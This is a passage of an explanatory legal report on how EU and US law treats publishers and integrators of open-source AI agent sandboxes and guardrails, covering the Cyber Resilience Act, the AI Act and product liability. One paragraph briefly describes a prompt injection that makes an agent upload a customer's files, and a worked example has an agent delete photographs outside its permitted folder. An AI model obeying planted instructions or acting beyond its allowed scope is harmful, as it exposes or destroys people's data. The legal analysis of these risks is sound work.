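A volunteer who publishes a library in her own name is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, even if companies build the library into products they sell. Only an organisation can be a steward. If she also sold a version with extra features, she would be the manufacturer of that version, but according to Orrick the free version would stay outside the Act.

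A foundation that runs the project would be a steward. OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* describes the Apache Software Foundation as "very probably" one. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and how vulnerabilities are handled. It must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act and give them the policy on a reasoned request. If it takes part in development, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in at the server that builds the library.

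A company that gives the library away but also builds it into a paid coding agent is the manufacturer of the agent, assuming that customers install the agent. It is probably also a steward for the library.

| Publisher and software | Likely role | Main duties | Penalties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's free library | None | None, though she may report flaws voluntarily | None |
| Foundation's free library | Steward | Security policy, cooperation with authorities and limited reporting, all from 11 December 2027 | Orders to correct failings, but no fines |
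| Company's free library | Probably steward | The same as the foundation's | The same as the foundation's |
| Company's paid agent | Manufacturer | Reporting since 11 September 2026; risk assessment, secure design, documentation and security updates from 11 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the maximum fine. For companies with a turnover above €600 million, the percentage limit is higher than the fixed limit. Separate rules govern compensation for people harmed by a faulty product.

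### Can a manufacturer also be a steward?

The company's position is the least certain of the three. Under the recitals, a component meant for other manufacturers' products counts as being on the market only if its original maker monetises it. The company earns money from the agent, so it has a good case that it does not monetise the library if the library works with any agent and needs no account. The case is weaker for a tool like Snyk's Agent Scan, which required a Snyk account.

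Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a steward differs between the English and French texts, as *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) points out. The English text describes a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which appears to bar any company that manufactures something else from being a steward. The French text has "other than the manufacturer", which bars a company only from holding both roles for the same product. All 24 language versions of the Act have equal legal force.

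The Commission's guidance is more lenient than either version. It lets a company be the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its free edition. A library inside a different paid product differs slightly from that case, but treating the company more strictly there would be odd, since the library and the agent are more distinct than two editions of one program.

A strict reading of the English text would also mean that the company could not be the library's steward, nor its manufacturer, because the company does not monetise the library. It would then have no duties for the library, while a foundation publishing the same code would have several. This strange result is a good reason to expect courts to accept the Commission's view, though none of the language versions clearly supports it.

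It is also unclear how much support makes a company a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. A company that publishes dozens of versions a year, as Anthropic has done with sandbox-runtime, probably meets the test of sustained support, while one that publishes a sandbox once and answers an occasional question probably does not. Many companies fall in between, for example because they lend a programmer to someone else's project one day a week.

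Two organisations may share the work of a steward, for example when a foundation hosts a sandbox but employees of the organisation that donated it still write most of the code. The recitals list hosting, governing and steering a project as forms of support, so both might qualify as stewards. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would fall mainly on the donor, because it applies to stewards only to the extent that they take part in development. The two should agree in writing who will send the report.

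Becoming a steward does not commit an organisation to maintaining the software indefinitely. OpenSSF explains in its handbook for stewards that an organisation may lose the status when it stops giving sustained support, and advises organisations to announce the change. The Act would therefore not have prevented LLM Guard's owner from archiving the toolkit.

### Does the steward role protect volunteers?

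In 2022, open-source developers feared the first proposal for the Act because it did not clearly separate commercial activity from hobby projects. Later changes reassured many of them. ds9a.nl's *EU CRA*, a blog post about the near-final text, tells developers who do not monetise their software that they can stop reading there. Fermigier also concludes that the adopted Act and the guidance spare individual contributors and projects that earn no money.

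Critics say the boundary of the steward role is unclear. According to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the ORC working group, which follows the Act for open-source organisations, lists open questions in its first white paper, including which national authority should supervise a steward in complicated cases. The group also notes that most open-source projects have no steward.

The two sides mostly have different people in mind. A volunteer who publishes free software in her own name is well protected because she is a natural person with no commercial activity. The steward role does not protect her directly. It protects organisations, which might otherwise have had to choose between taking on a manufacturer's full duties and withdrawing their support.

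The boundary matters most to volunteers who form an organisation. If three friends set up an association to hold their sandbox project's name and donations, the association might become a steward even though their work hasn't changed. The legal risk is small, since stewards cannot be fined, but the association would have to write a policy and answer official requests. The Commission could help by stating how much support an organisation can give a project before it becomes a steward.

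Other people's duties will also affect volunteers. A manufacturer that must report an attack within a day may write to the library's maintainer in the middle of the night. The maintainer is free to ignore the message, since the Act makes the manufacturer responsible. The Act provides no money for her if she helps, and Fermigier lists who pays maintainers as an unresolved question.

### What the integrator has to check

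An integrator that sells an installed agent is its manufacturer. From 11 December 2027, the whole agent must meet the Act's requirements, including the parts other people wrote. The integrator must exercise due diligence, which means checking each outside component as thoroughly as the risk requires. A sandbox that protects a customer's passwords, for example, needs more checking than a library that formats dates. The integrator does not become responsible for the sandbox project itself.

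The recitals suggest four checks, and a manufacturer may need to make only some of them. Each has limits for an open-source sandbox.

| Suggested check | What it can establish for an open-source sandbox |
|---|---|
| Look for the CE marking, the maker's sign that a product meets EU rules | Usually nothing, because stewards may not use the marking and free libraries outside the market do not need it |
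| Review the history of security updates | Whether the project is still active, which would rule out an archived one like LLM Guard |
| Search public vulnerability databases | Whether the chosen version has a listed flaw, but not whether it has an unlisted one |
| Run additional security tests | Whether the sandbox blocks forbidden files and addresses in the integrator's own product |

The first three checks take minutes but would miss an unannounced flaw, so the integrator should treat the tests as necessary for a component whose main purpose is to stop an agent.

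An integrator that finds a vulnerability in the sandbox must tell the maintainer and fix it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share that too. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed a change in the final guidance that lets companies use established disclosure channels instead of a prescribed format. The duty to share fixes could help maintainers with their backlog, since a report with a working fix takes less effort to handle. The maintainer does not have to accept the fix, so an integrator may have to keep its own modified copy.

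That copy could be needed for years. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years unless they expect customers to use the product for less. If the sandbox's owner archives it after one year, the integrator still has to repair or replace it for the remaining four. The Commission lets manufacturers repair only the latest version if they meet certain conditions, including letting customers upgrade for free.

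Labelling software a "preview" does little to exempt its manufacturer from these duties. Manufacturers may release unfinished software only after a risk assessment, and only for as long as they need to test it and collect feedback. A company that sold an agent as a "preview" for two years would have trouble meeting that time limit.

The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which someone formally confirms facts about an open-source project's security. A company that uses a sandbox could pay for an attestation that every other integrator could rely on. Giacomoni (2026) argues in *ORC's Joint Statement* that this could reduce duplicated checks and bring projects long-term funding. No such programme existed by mid-September 2026, so the funding remains hypothetical.

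### Reporting an attack since September 2026

Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident could be, for example, an attacker breaking into the manufacturer's update system and using it to send harmful code to customers. The duty also covers products that were on the market before September 2026.

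Reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team through a single online platform. Suppose a company becomes aware at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its agent's sandbox, and releases a fix a week later.

| Step | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Tuesday 8 December, 10:00 |
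| Fuller notification, with the nature of the flaw and any steps users can take | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Thursday 10 December, 10:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a repair or other remedy is available | Monday 28 December |

The company must submit its final report on a severe incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. It must also tell affected customers what happened and how they can protect themselves. If it does not do so in time, the national response team may tell them instead.

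Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a company becomes aware, and the 24 hours start, once a prompt initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. This may be later than the first suspicious message. The company should keep its own record of that moment, because the reporting platform opened without a field for it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Small companies still have to send the early warning, but authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

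A flaw in a dependency has to be reported only if the product contains the vulnerable code and can run it, as Fermigier explains. If attackers exploited the Windows part of a sandbox, a company whose agent ran only on Macs and never used that code would not have to report the flaw.

Prompt injection attacks are harder to classify. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent upload a customer's files to an approved address. The product has failed to protect sensitive data, which is one of the signs of a severe incident, even though no program has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A cautious company would report a successful theft of this kind but would have no reason to report each attempt its sandbox blocked.

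The reporting duty would not have required Anthropic to announce the two network flaws in its sandbox, because no public evidence shows that attackers used them. A duty that applies from 11 December 2027 fits such cases better. Annex I of the Act will then require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product and the severity. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to update.

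Stewards' reporting duties also start on 11 December 2027. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the September deadline gave open-source projects no new duty, but that manufacturers may already be contacting them for help.

### Container runtimes, firewalls and the open-source route

Most manufacturers may assess their own products against the Act. Annex III lists two classes of "important" products that face stricter assessment. Class I includes operating systems, password managers and software that removes malware. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards. Class II includes firewalls, systems that detect or prevent intrusions, and container runtimes, which run packaged programs in isolation. Class II products normally need an independent assessor.

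Neither class lists agent sandboxes or guardrail models, so whether a product belongs depends on its core functionality. Containing an important component does not make a product important. cyberresilienceact.eu gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system but is not one. Likewise, a coding agent with a built-in sandbox is a tool for writing code, and its maker can normally assess it without outside help.

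A sandbox that a company sells separately is harder to classify. If it runs and manages containers, it may well be a container runtime. A sandbox like Anthropic's confines ordinary commands instead, so it is less like a container runtime. Its proxy filters network traffic as a firewall does, but that is only one of the sandbox's functions. A separate product that mainly filtered agents' traffic would be much more likely to count as a firewall.

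Guardrail models classify text by its meaning, which is somewhat different from what a network firewall does. But authorities can look at promotional material when they determine a product's core functionality, so a vendor that advertises its guardrail as an "AI firewall" or promises to stop intrusions could find it harder to avoid the stricter class. Vendors should compare their products with the detailed descriptions in the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2392.

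Under Article 32(5), manufacturers of open-source products in these classes may use the ordinary procedures, including self-assessment, if they make the technical documentation public when they place the product on the market. This helps a company that charges for an open-source container runtime. A volunteer or steward doesn't need this option, because free software that nobody monetises requires no assessment. A company selling a closed product can't use this option, even if most of the code inside is open source.

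The route lets outsiders read the documentation in return for the lighter assessment. The documentation must include the manufacturer's cybersecurity risk assessment, so a reviewer could compare the promised protection with the code, though a public document still gives less assurance than an independent test.

### Safety components under the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The EU has since amended the Act, so a company should check the amended text before relying on this definition. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

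The definition is broad enough to include some sandboxes, but it matters mainly when the component is an AI system. A guardrail model would be an AI system, while a policy engine that only applies rules written by people normally would not. The guardrail model could count as high-risk if a company intended it as a safety component in, for example, a water supply.

Suppose a water company lets an agent adjust its pumps and uses a guardrail model to block commands that could burst a pipe. The model would probably be high-risk because it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. If the company used a model only to detect prompt injection, that model might not be high-risk, because the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. One model could do both jobs, so its provider would have to state the intended purpose carefully.

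Article 25 requires the supplier of a tool or component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, the company that places the system on the market under its name. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2024 text exempts suppliers that offer their tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence.

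The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. This does not affect sandboxes or policy engines, but it could affect gpt-oss-safeguard, which does one kind of task yet can apply any written policy. If the model counts as general-purpose, OpenAI cannot rely on the exemption, despite the open licence.

Suppose a company builds an agent that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use, and adds a policy engine to stop the agent from reading certain files. The company can insist on an agreement covering test results and access for its engineers if it buys the engine as a commercial service, but if it downloads an open-source engine, the publisher doesn't have to sign one.

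The company's duties are the same in both cases. It has to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. With the open-source engine, it has to gather the evidence by reading the code and testing the engine inside the finished agent, or pay someone to do so. It must also check each new version, because the exemption lets the publisher change a default setting without telling the company.

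## Who pays for harm when the component fails?

Authorities can fine a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the fine does not go to the person whose files an agent destroyed. Her compensation depends on contracts, product liability law and negligence law.

Suppose that in early 2027 a customer leaves a disk of family photographs at a photo shop, which uses an AI agent to sort them. The agent is allowed to change only one folder, but it mistakes the pictures in another folder for duplicates and deletes them. The agent's sandbox should have blocked the deletion, but a bug let it through. A data-recovery firm charges the customer €1,500 to restore the pictures.

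Four parties could have to pay for the harm. The publisher put the sandbox on GitHub for free under the MIT licence. The integrator built the sandbox into the agent it sells. The shop deployed the agent. The customer bears the cost if she can't recover it from the others.

### What the licences exclude

The MIT licence supplies software "as is", without a warranty of any kind, so the publisher does not promise that the sandbox works or suits any purpose. It also excludes the authors' liability for any claim, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue without a contract.

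Section 7 of the Apache-2.0 license disclaims warranties and leaves users to judge whether the software is suitable. Section 8 excludes contributors' liability, including for negligence, except where the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Section 9 lets an integrator offer its own warranty only if it agrees to indemnify the sandbox's contributors against any claims that result from that warranty.

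A post on the Hansen Partnership blog explains that open-source licences have had such clauses from the start, because developers could not sustain an open-ended duty to fix problems for everyone who gets their code for free. In *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing*, McQuaid, who maintains the software installation tool Homebrew, concludes from the licences that maintainers have no obligations to users.

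The clauses protect the publisher best against the integrator, which was allowed to copy the sandbox only under the licence. If the integrator compensated the customer and then sued the publisher to recover the money, the publisher could rely on the disclaimer. The customer never copied the sandbox and has probably never heard of it. Contracts generally bind only the people who make them, so a disclaimer that the integrator accepted does not remove the customer's right to sue the publisher for negligence.

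She would still have to convince a court that the publisher owed her a duty of care and was careless. Boone writes in *No good deed goes unpunished* that until recently developers generally assumed nobody could hold them liable in negligence for open-source code, and that they added disclaimers to reinforce this.

### Product liability in the EU

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, the customer has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the integrator proves otherwise.

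The court can also order the integrator to disclose evidence. The customer's expert can read the sandbox's code on GitHub without such an order, but would need one to see the settings the integrator used.

Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. "Mere source code" does not, because the Directive classes it as information. This boundary is unclear for languages such as Python, because programs in them are often distributed as source code and run from it.

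A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If its purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm, and a sandbox is also meant to prevent damage. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a "research preview" label would not by itself protect the integrator from liability.

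The integrator is liable for the whole agent, including components that other people wrote. The Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer published the sandbox, the customer can therefore claim for its bug from the integrator but not from the volunteer, an outcome the recitals describe.

A publisher that supplies the sandbox commercially is liable as the maker of a defective component. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is less clear whether a company is liable if it gives the sandbox away to promote its paid products, because the Directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act does not settle this question for the Directive.

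If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full €1,500 from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other under national law. The integrator cannot seek a share from a small software company if it agreed by contract to waive that right. No court has yet decided whether accepting the MIT licence counts as such an agreement. A commercial publisher is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the harness ran the command outside the sandbox.

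If an attacker had caused the deletion through a prompt injection, the integrator would still owe the full amount for a defective agent. A court could reduce the amount if the customer's own carelessness contributed to the loss. The integrator could also try to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the bug, but this would be difficult when anyone can read and test the code.

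The Directive covers products, not services such as sorting pictures. It treats the shop as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as when the shop puts its own name on the agent. Otherwise the customer's claim against the shop depends on national contract and negligence law. Her case would be stronger if the shop had not backed up the disk before running the agent.

No contract can limit the customer's rights under the Directive, so she can still claim against the integrator even if the sandbox's licence, the integrator's terms of use or a form she signed at the shop excludes liability.

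### When the files are a business's

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The table shows how the customer's position changes with the facts.

| What the agent did | Claim under the Directive? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted private photographs | Yes, for the cost of restoring them | Contract or negligence claim against the shop |
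| Deleted private photographs that she can restore free from a backup | No, because she has no material loss | Few, for the same reason |
| Deleted pictures that a freelance photographer uses for work | No | Contract or negligence |
| Deleted a company's pictures | No, because a company is not a natural person | Contract or negligence |
| Uploaded private photographs to a stranger | No, because a leak is not destruction | Data protection law |

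The rule for data is stricter than the rule for physical property. If the agent ruined a laptop that the freelancer used for both work and family, she could claim for the laptop but not for any files she used even partly for work. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering only data used exclusively for professional purposes, but Article 6 has no such qualification and recital 22 rules it out.

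A business customer therefore depends mainly on contracts, which can limit liability. Suppose the pictures belong to an advertising agency that loses €40,000 of work. If the shop's contract with the agency makes it fully liable, the shop pays €40,000. If the integrator's contract with the shop caps liability at a year's fees of €600, the shop recovers that amount and bears the other €39,400. The integrator is unlikely to recover its €600 from the publisher, because the MIT licence disclaims liability. If the shop's contract instead excludes liability for lost data, the agency bears the whole loss. National courts may refuse to enforce some of these limits, particularly after gross negligence.

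The exclusion of leaks also leaves a large gap for agent sandboxes, which often exist to keep passwords and private files from leaving a computer. The two network flaws in Anthropic's sandbox could have exposed data without destroying any. A person whose data leaked could sue under data protection law if someone had broken that law, but a company whose trade secrets leaked would again need a contract or a negligence claim.

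### How far the new rules have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

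At least four countries have adopted laws implementing the new EU Product Liability Directive. In November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the number and adoption date of Lithuania's act, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

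A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. In a country that has not passed a law to implement it, the customer would have to rely on the old law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline. The old rules, from 1985, leave it unclear whether software is a product. They also still apply to an agent put on the market before 9 December 2026, unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

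Germany's law could affect even a volunteer publisher, because it lets courts order people outside the lawsuit, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. A sandbox's maintainer might have to hand over private reports about the bug, even though she owes the customer nothing. Any order must be proportionate, and she may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

The UK has not adopted the Directive, though Northern Ireland must apply it under a separate agreement with the EU. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

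### Is software a product in the United States?

In the United States, the photo shop's customer would face a different obstacle. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, explains that since the mid-1990s US courts have mostly left harm from software to contract law, especially when it causes only economic loss and no physical injury. Software contracts usually disclaim warranties and limit liability, so victims recover little or nothing. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, agrees that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic losses from bad code. It is uncertain whether a court would treat deleted photographs as damaged property or as an economic loss.

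State courts make most US product liability law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers, summarises it in "Restatements", which are influential but not binding unless a court adopts them. The Third Restatement defines a product as a tangible object, but it also includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. According to Choi, whether software counts as a product is unsettled.

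Courts have begun to accept the argument for some AI products. *What you ship might sue you* (Pusey, 2025) cites a Florida case against the chatbot maker Character Technologies. In May 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling about a commercial app and a teenager's death, so it gives limited help to someone who lost files because a free sandbox failed.

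### Two American rules that might reach the publisher

Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, a company that sells or distributes a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the product, and that work made the product defective and caused the harm. The bug in the sandbox would count as a defect in the component. If the sandbox worked but the integrator had switched it off, the publisher would be liable only if it had helped design that arrangement.

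The rule applies to those in the business of supplying components. A volunteer could deny being in that business, but a company that gives away a sandbox while selling related products would have more trouble doing so.

Section 324A of the Second Restatement concerns people who undertake to protect others, with or without pay, so it could matter to publishers who give their components away. Courts have considered it, for example, when an insurer inspected a factory and missed a danger that later injured a worker. The table applies the section's conditions to two kinds of publisher.

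| Condition | Publisher that only posts the code | Publisher that also checks the integrator's settings |
|---|---|---|
| It undertook a service for the integrator | Doubtful, since it may not know that the integrator exists | Likely |
| It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect other people or their property | Arguable, given what a sandbox is for | Likely |
| It did not take reasonable care | Depends on how the bug arose | Depends on what the check missed |
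| Its carelessness increased the risk, it took over the integrator's duty to the customer, or someone relied on its work | Possible, if the integrator removed permission prompts because it trusted the sandbox | More likely, because the integrator asked for the check |
| The result was physical harm | Uncertain for deleted files | Uncertain for deleted files |

No reported US decision appears to have applied section 5 or section 324A to free open-source code, and Choi says such code has long escaped tort liability. Meyers and Gibert knew of no legal case even against people linked to deliberately malicious packages (*Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, 2024).

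In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of people who volunteer for nonprofits, but not that of the nonprofits themselves. If a foundation ran the sandbox project, the Act might protect an unpaid maintainer, but the foundation could still be liable. A volunteer who published the sandbox alone would not qualify for this protection.

The American customer would probably make a claim against the shop first. A business that takes in someone's property to work on it generally has to take reasonable care of it, and for that claim she would not need to prove that software is a product.

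### Should publishers be liable?

Most people who write about software liability want to exempt open-source developers. Choi cites a 2024 review of the legal literature that found no article endorsing their inclusion. The 2023 US national cybersecurity strategy also said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product.

Defenders of the exemption argue that volunteers donate their work, that everyone gains from shared code, and that publishing code is a form of free expression. They add that a volunteer is unlikely to have insurance or enough money to compensate victims, so suing her would do the customer little good and could persuade other volunteers to stop publishing.

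Choi rejects a general exemption from liability for open source. US courts do not normally excuse a donor of contaminated food just because the food was a gift, and he would treat donated code the same way. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* extends the argument to AI models and traces the supposed immunity of open source to a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Choi also points out that maintainers often know best how their code can fail, and that they have less reason to prevent failures if they never pay for them.

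Choi cites a 2023 industry report that found that only 11% of open-source projects were actively maintained. Many of these projects also have no income, so the figure does not show that immunity from liability causes neglect. Liability would not give a volunteer more time to fix bugs. The easiest way for her to reduce her risk would be to archive the project, and people could keep using the old copies.

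The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to improve maintenance at a company with paid staff and insurance. This supports the EU's decision to exempt noncommercial publishers but not commercial ones. The exemption would be too generous if it also covered a large company that gives away a sandbox, encourages others to rely on it and then neglects it.

Meyers and Gibert suggest that developers who knowingly distribute malicious code should perhaps be held responsible for it, despite the "as is" clause. Such a rule would not worry honest volunteers, but victims of an attack like the one on xz Utils would still have to find out whom to sue.

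### Making the integrator pay

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to advise on cyber defence, proposed in 2020 to make the "final goods assembler" liable for harm from known flaws it had not fixed. In the photo shop case, the assembler would be the integrator. It earns money from the agent, can test the sandbox inside it, and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. The EU Directive also covers flaws that nobody had reported.

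Choi considers it impractical to put the whole burden on such companies, since they cannot inspect every open-source package they use. Some US commentators would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. It is unclear who that is in the case of the deleted photographs. The publisher could probably have found the bug most cheaply, but the integrator could have made the agent move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them.

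Supporters also expect liable integrators to pay for the upkeep of the components they use. Meyers and Gibert doubt this. They think companies might instead write more of their own code or restrict their programmers to a list of approved packages. Both work for Chainguard, which sells vetted open-source software and would benefit from such lists. Their prediction is still plausible, because an integrator can meet its duty to the customer by repairing its private copy of the sandbox without paying the maintainer.

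They also propose that integrators avoid components that no longer receive support. This rule would give companies that still ship LLM Guard a reason to replace it or maintain a fork. But it would need a clear definition of "unsupported", because a small program may go years without needing a change.

Musser criticises proposals that cover only security flaws. He argues that the boundary between security flaws and other flaws is technically unclear, and that tort law makes no similar distinction elsewhere. In the photo shop case, a security-only law would probably cover the loss if an attacker had used the sandbox's bug to delete the pictures. Because the agent deleted them by mistake, the law might not cover the loss, even though the bug and the lost files are the same.

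European politicians disagree about whether to add a separate AI liability law. The Commission proposed one in 2022 that would have made it easier for businesses and individuals to prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act does not help the advertising agency, because it contains duties and fines but no right to compensation.

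### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Choi favours a limited safe harbour modelled on the rules for food and blood donations. US federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. A similar rule for code would protect a volunteer who overlooked the bug in the sandbox, but not one who concealed it.

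Others would base the protection on how a company develops its software. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who writes on cybersecurity policy, has proposed a minimum standard that forbids obvious mistakes, such as writing a password into the code, and a safe harbour for companies that follow good development practices. The integrator could then escape liability for a hard-to-find bug if it had tested the sandbox properly. The main drawback is that the customer would then pay her own recovery costs.

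A safe harbour also needs reliable evidence that the company met its conditions. The US government has required its software suppliers to attest that they follow secure practices, but Choi finds that the requirements are weak and that a false statement has only minor consequences. Conditions that outsiders can check would work better. One such condition for a sandbox could be publishing an advisory for every security flaw, which would also have informed Claude Code's users about the second network flaw.

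Insurance makes it more likely that the liable party can pay, but it does not decide who is liable. In a non-binding request, Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider a privately financed compensation fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. Italy has gone further with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets victims of harm from AI systems claim directly from the liable party's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

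A compensation fund could pay a customer whose integrator had gone bankrupt. It could also pay when nobody is legally liable, and the Directive lets member states arrange this. If integrators financed the fund, volunteers could keep their exemption without leaving the customer to bear the loss.

Shared components make this kind of insurance harder to provide, because agents that share a sandbox can fail together. If each failure cost €1 million, an insurer that covered ten such agents could owe €10 million at once. Before setting a price, the insurer would need to know which components its customers share, and few companies publish that information.
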